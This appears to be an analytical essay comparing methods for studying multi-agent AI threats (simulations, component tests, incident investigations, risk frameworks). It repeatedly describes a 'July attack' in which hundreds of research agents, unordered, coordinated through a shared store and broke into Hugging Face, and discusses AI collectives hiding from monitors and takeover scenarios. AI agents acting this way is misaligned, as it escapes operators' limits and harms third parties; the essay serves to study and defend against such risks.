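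Bariach and Law conclude that the proper unit of analysis is the environment agents share, including its incentives, and that people should invest as much in shaping it as in aligning individual models. They use "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour does not become predictable when their members are aligned one at a time. Even a fleet of well-aligned agents would meet agents that serve different interests, have gone rogue or never had safeguards.

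The July attack partly supports Bariach and Law, since the shared store and the unsolvable tasks did much to bring the group together. But different models can behave very differently in the same environment. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, for example, only the newest model almost always agreed to a truce. An analyst who studied only the environment would miss these differences. Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential.

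It is also unclear who would set the rules. Bariach and Law cite Thomas Hobbes, who thought people could escape constant conflict by giving up some freedoms to a sovereign. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, thinks several sovereigns are more likely than one. A few platforms would govern their own agents tightly, and nobody could settle disputes between platforms. Analysts would then have to study several environments and the interactions between them.

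### Simulated societies

In a simulation, actual AI models make the choices that a game-theoretic analysis would assume. Researchers can change one condition and run the simulation again, which they can't do with a real incident. Anthropic's multi-agent experiments are valuable mainly because they allow this kind of comparison, which provides much stronger evidence than a single run of a simulated society.

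Researchers at Y Combinator and Olam Labs gave 50 agents three hours to build a thriving civilisation in the game Minecraft, hoping to learn about incidents such as the July attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’*, zombies killed many of the agents on the first night, and the survivors dropped many of their ambitious projects. Four of them once took 11 minutes to decide who would be in charge of fertilising one block of wheat.

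Large groups of agents can be dangerous even though the Minecraft agents became bureaucratic. The July group was more than 20 times as large and broke into Hugging Face three days after its members began exchanging notes. The Minecraft agents had a vague goal and lost little when they died, whereas the July agents had a definite obstacle and days to work on it. The researchers noticed similar bureaucracy among coding agents, which is a reason to look for it in other groups but not to predict it there.

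The same project had teams of GPT and Claude agents play a strategy game, which the GPT teams won 6–1. The researchers thought the GPT agents acted more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader, and they credited the hive with the better strategy. But evenly matched teams would finish at least that far apart in one series out of eight. The teams also ran on different models, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from their organisation and how much from their abilities.

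Results can also depend on how many agents are simulated. The simulations by Ren and colleagues would have pointed to the opposite conclusion about misinformation if they had stopped at one malicious agent instead of going beyond ten. Baronchelli's *AI: the swarm is here*, written after the July attack, raises the open question of when a larger population becomes a different kind of system. To forecast from a simulation, researchers would have to show that a pattern holds as they vary the number of agents, the models and the stakes.

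### Component tests and investigations

Tests such as RepliBench can rule out a scenario for a model that clearly fails them, at least until its developer improves it or gives it better tools. Passing is weaker evidence that the scenario is possible, because the agent would also have to combine its abilities. Suppose a plan has 20 parts and an agent completes each of them 90% of the time. It would complete all 20 only about 12% of the time, or about 82% if it could retry each part once. How well an agent recovers from mistakes may therefore matter more than its average score, though real defenders may not allow a second attempt.

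Incident investigations examine agents outside an invented world. The July case shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack that nobody ordered, which earlier writers could only argue was possible. It does not show how often this happens, because nobody has counted the comparable tests in which agents could have attacked but did not. The investigators also could not rerun the research model, so they could not establish which conditions were necessary for the attack.

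Known incidents are also an unrepresentative sample, since a group has to attract attention before anyone investigates it. If companies noticed one group in five, they could estimate the total by multiplying the number of known groups by five, but the groups they missed would probably be better at hiding than the ones they found. Investigations also come late. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* contrasts systems that coordinate at machine speed with institutions that investigate afterward. The main reports on the July attack appeared about six weeks after it.

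### Risk analysis under one authority and under several

Companies that already run groups of agents need to look for possible failures before an incident occurs. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research group Gradient Institute, describes a structured way to do this. It covers only systems in which one organisation controls every agent. The report helps a company identify possible failures and gather evidence about their likelihood, but the company still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

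The report describes six main types of failure:

- one agent's errors spread through the group;
- agents misunderstand messages or lose information;
- similar models fail on the same input;
- agents confirm one another's mistakes;
- agents make wrong assumptions about what others know or want;
- agents pursue goals that make sense separately but produce a poor result together.

No single test can measure all of these, so Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations, records of real use, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to break the system. Testing should proceed in stages so that early mistakes do little damage. Reid and colleagues judge evidence by its validity, which includes whether a test measures what it claims to, gives consistent results and matches events outside the test. The Minecraft civilisation is weakest on the last criterion.

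Reid and colleagues concentrated on unreliable agents because, in 2025, most risks to organisations came from agents that weren't capable enough. They advised readers to follow research into deception as models improved. A year later, the July agents caused harm through persistence and skill. A company that checked only for the six failures in their framework might not have considered that risk.

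*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which largely the same team prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, extends the analysis to agents with different owners. It traces how a risk factor, a condition that makes failure more likely, leads to a failure and then to its consequences. Prevention controls interrupt this path before a failure, and recovery controls limit the harm afterwards. Both rely on foundations such as logs and agent identities, and further checks test whether the controls work. The framework has three tiers, which differ in the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

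| | One organisation | Several organisations with agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why agents can be trusted | The organisation knows where each one came from | A shared framework or a mediator stands behind them | They verify one another, or there is no trust |
| Where new risks come from | Unplanned group behaviour and cascading errors | Conflicting incentives and partners whose workings are hidden | Partners nobody can verify, and the behaviour of whole populations |
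| Who can act | The organisation | The organisation and whoever runs the shared framework | The organisation, together with others who adopt common standards |

There is little evidence so far about the last two tiers. According to the team's consultations with industry, companies seldom connected agents on purpose in mid-2026, except in coding systems that create their own subagents. Some outward-facing systems combined several agents, but these typically only passed a task from one agent to the next.

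Like Bariach and Law's work, the framework covers what agents share, called the substrate, which can be a network, a protocol or a set of files. In July, the substrate was OpenAI's software store. The store and the impossible tasks were both risk factors. The failure was coordination between agents that were supposed to work separately, and the consequence was the break-in. Separate stores would have been a prevention control, and testing whether agents could reach one another would have shown whether the separation worked.

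The case also exposes a weakness in the tiers. Under the framework, an organisation enters an open environment by choosing to operate there. OpenAI owned every agent in the test and meant to keep them off the internet, which would place the test in the first tier, but the agents reached another company. A company that classifies a system by its own intentions may prepare for the wrong tier. The framework also leaves out people who break the rules they have agreed to, so it offers little help with a coup or a state's espionage.

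### One mind, or many separate agents

Every method requires the analyst to decide who the actor is, and many analysts decide by default. Some treat the group as one mind. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (2026), the philosopher Christian List says a group counts as an agent only if it represents its environment, has goals, and can interact with the environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public space does not qualify, even if it has properties that no individual has.

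The July group arguably met all three conditions, since its board contained a shared description of the scorer and its members acted on that description. But a group can meet them without being a single mind, just as a company can act as an agent while its employees disagree. One July agent refused to join what it called "clearly infrastructure hacking". An analyst who assumes a single mind would not expect refusals or think to ask what made that agent different.

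Identical weights don't guarantee unity. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* cites research in which language models identified variously with their weights, their current instance, their persona or their whole model family. A conversation on an unrelated subject could change which of these a model identified with, and that affected its behaviour. If the July agents came to identify with a swarm by using the message board, contact partly caused their unity, and keeping them apart might have prevented it. Nobody has tested this explanation on those agents.

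The opposite error is to treat the group as a sum of separate agents and assume that safe members must make a safe group and average members an average one. List describes a study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller took the most common answer to each question in students' multiple-choice exams. Those answers together scored much higher than the average student did, even though the class had no goal as a group.

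Baronchelli tries to avoid both errors. He describes the July attack as "collective cognition", in which agents pooled their memory, discoveries and work. This does not require the agents or the group to be conscious. He thinks asking whether a single model behaves well is still useful but is the "wrong size" of question. Experiments could sometimes show whether agents were working as a group. If researchers cut the agents' communication channel and the joint work stopped, the group probably depended on communication. If nothing changed, the agents were probably acting separately, or acting alike because they shared weights.

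Darius and colleagues define emergent behaviour as group behaviour that nobody can deduce or explain from the members' behaviour alone. This definition can make groups seem more mysterious than they are. Wijk and colleagues explained much of the July attack from individual transcripts once they could see which messages each agent had read. Tests of isolated agents would have missed those messages, but an analyst who has them can explain the result without assuming a group mind.

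### Which assumptions can be tested

Each method can check some of the assumptions in a threat model and has to take others for granted.

| Method | What it can test | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenario | Whether events fit together, and dated claims once the date has passed | Motives, and how people would respond |
| Stepwise estimate | Which steps affect the answer most | The list of steps, their probabilities and the links between them |
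| Game theory | Whether a conclusion follows from stated payoffs | That real agents have those payoffs and reason that way |
| Simulated society | Whether particular models coordinate under set conditions | That the result carries over to larger groups and real stakes |
| Component test | Whether an agent has a necessary ability | That agents would use their abilities and could combine them |
| Structured risk analysis | Whether somebody can prevent or limit each failure on the list | That the list includes the failures that matter |
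| Incident investigation | Whether agents have done something at least once | That the records are complete and the case is not a fluke |

Several assumptions behind the most serious scenarios have not been tested directly. Nobody has observed a collective keep one aim for months while most of its members were replaced. Researchers could study this safely in a long simulation. They could also simulate a population that has to support itself with what it earns while defenders remove its members. However, they would have to invent both the earnings and the defenders, and the result would depend on those choices.

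Scale is harder to test. No experiment has involved anywhere near the hundreds of millions of agents in Karnofsky's scenario, so researchers would have to study a series of smaller groups and see whether the trend continues. Bargains are even harder to test, because some threat models require AI systems with different goals to keep a deal after people have lost control, and nobody can create that situation to study it. Researchers can offer agents a similar deal in a game, but agents that realise it is a game may behave differently.

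Concealment is also hard to study because a search that finds no hidden groups can mean either that there are none or that they hid well. To help tell which, a company can plant harmless test groups and count how many its monitors find. An empty search is stronger evidence that there are no hidden groups if the monitors find 19 of 20 test groups than if they find 5. But this measures only how well the monitors detect groups like the ones people thought to plant.
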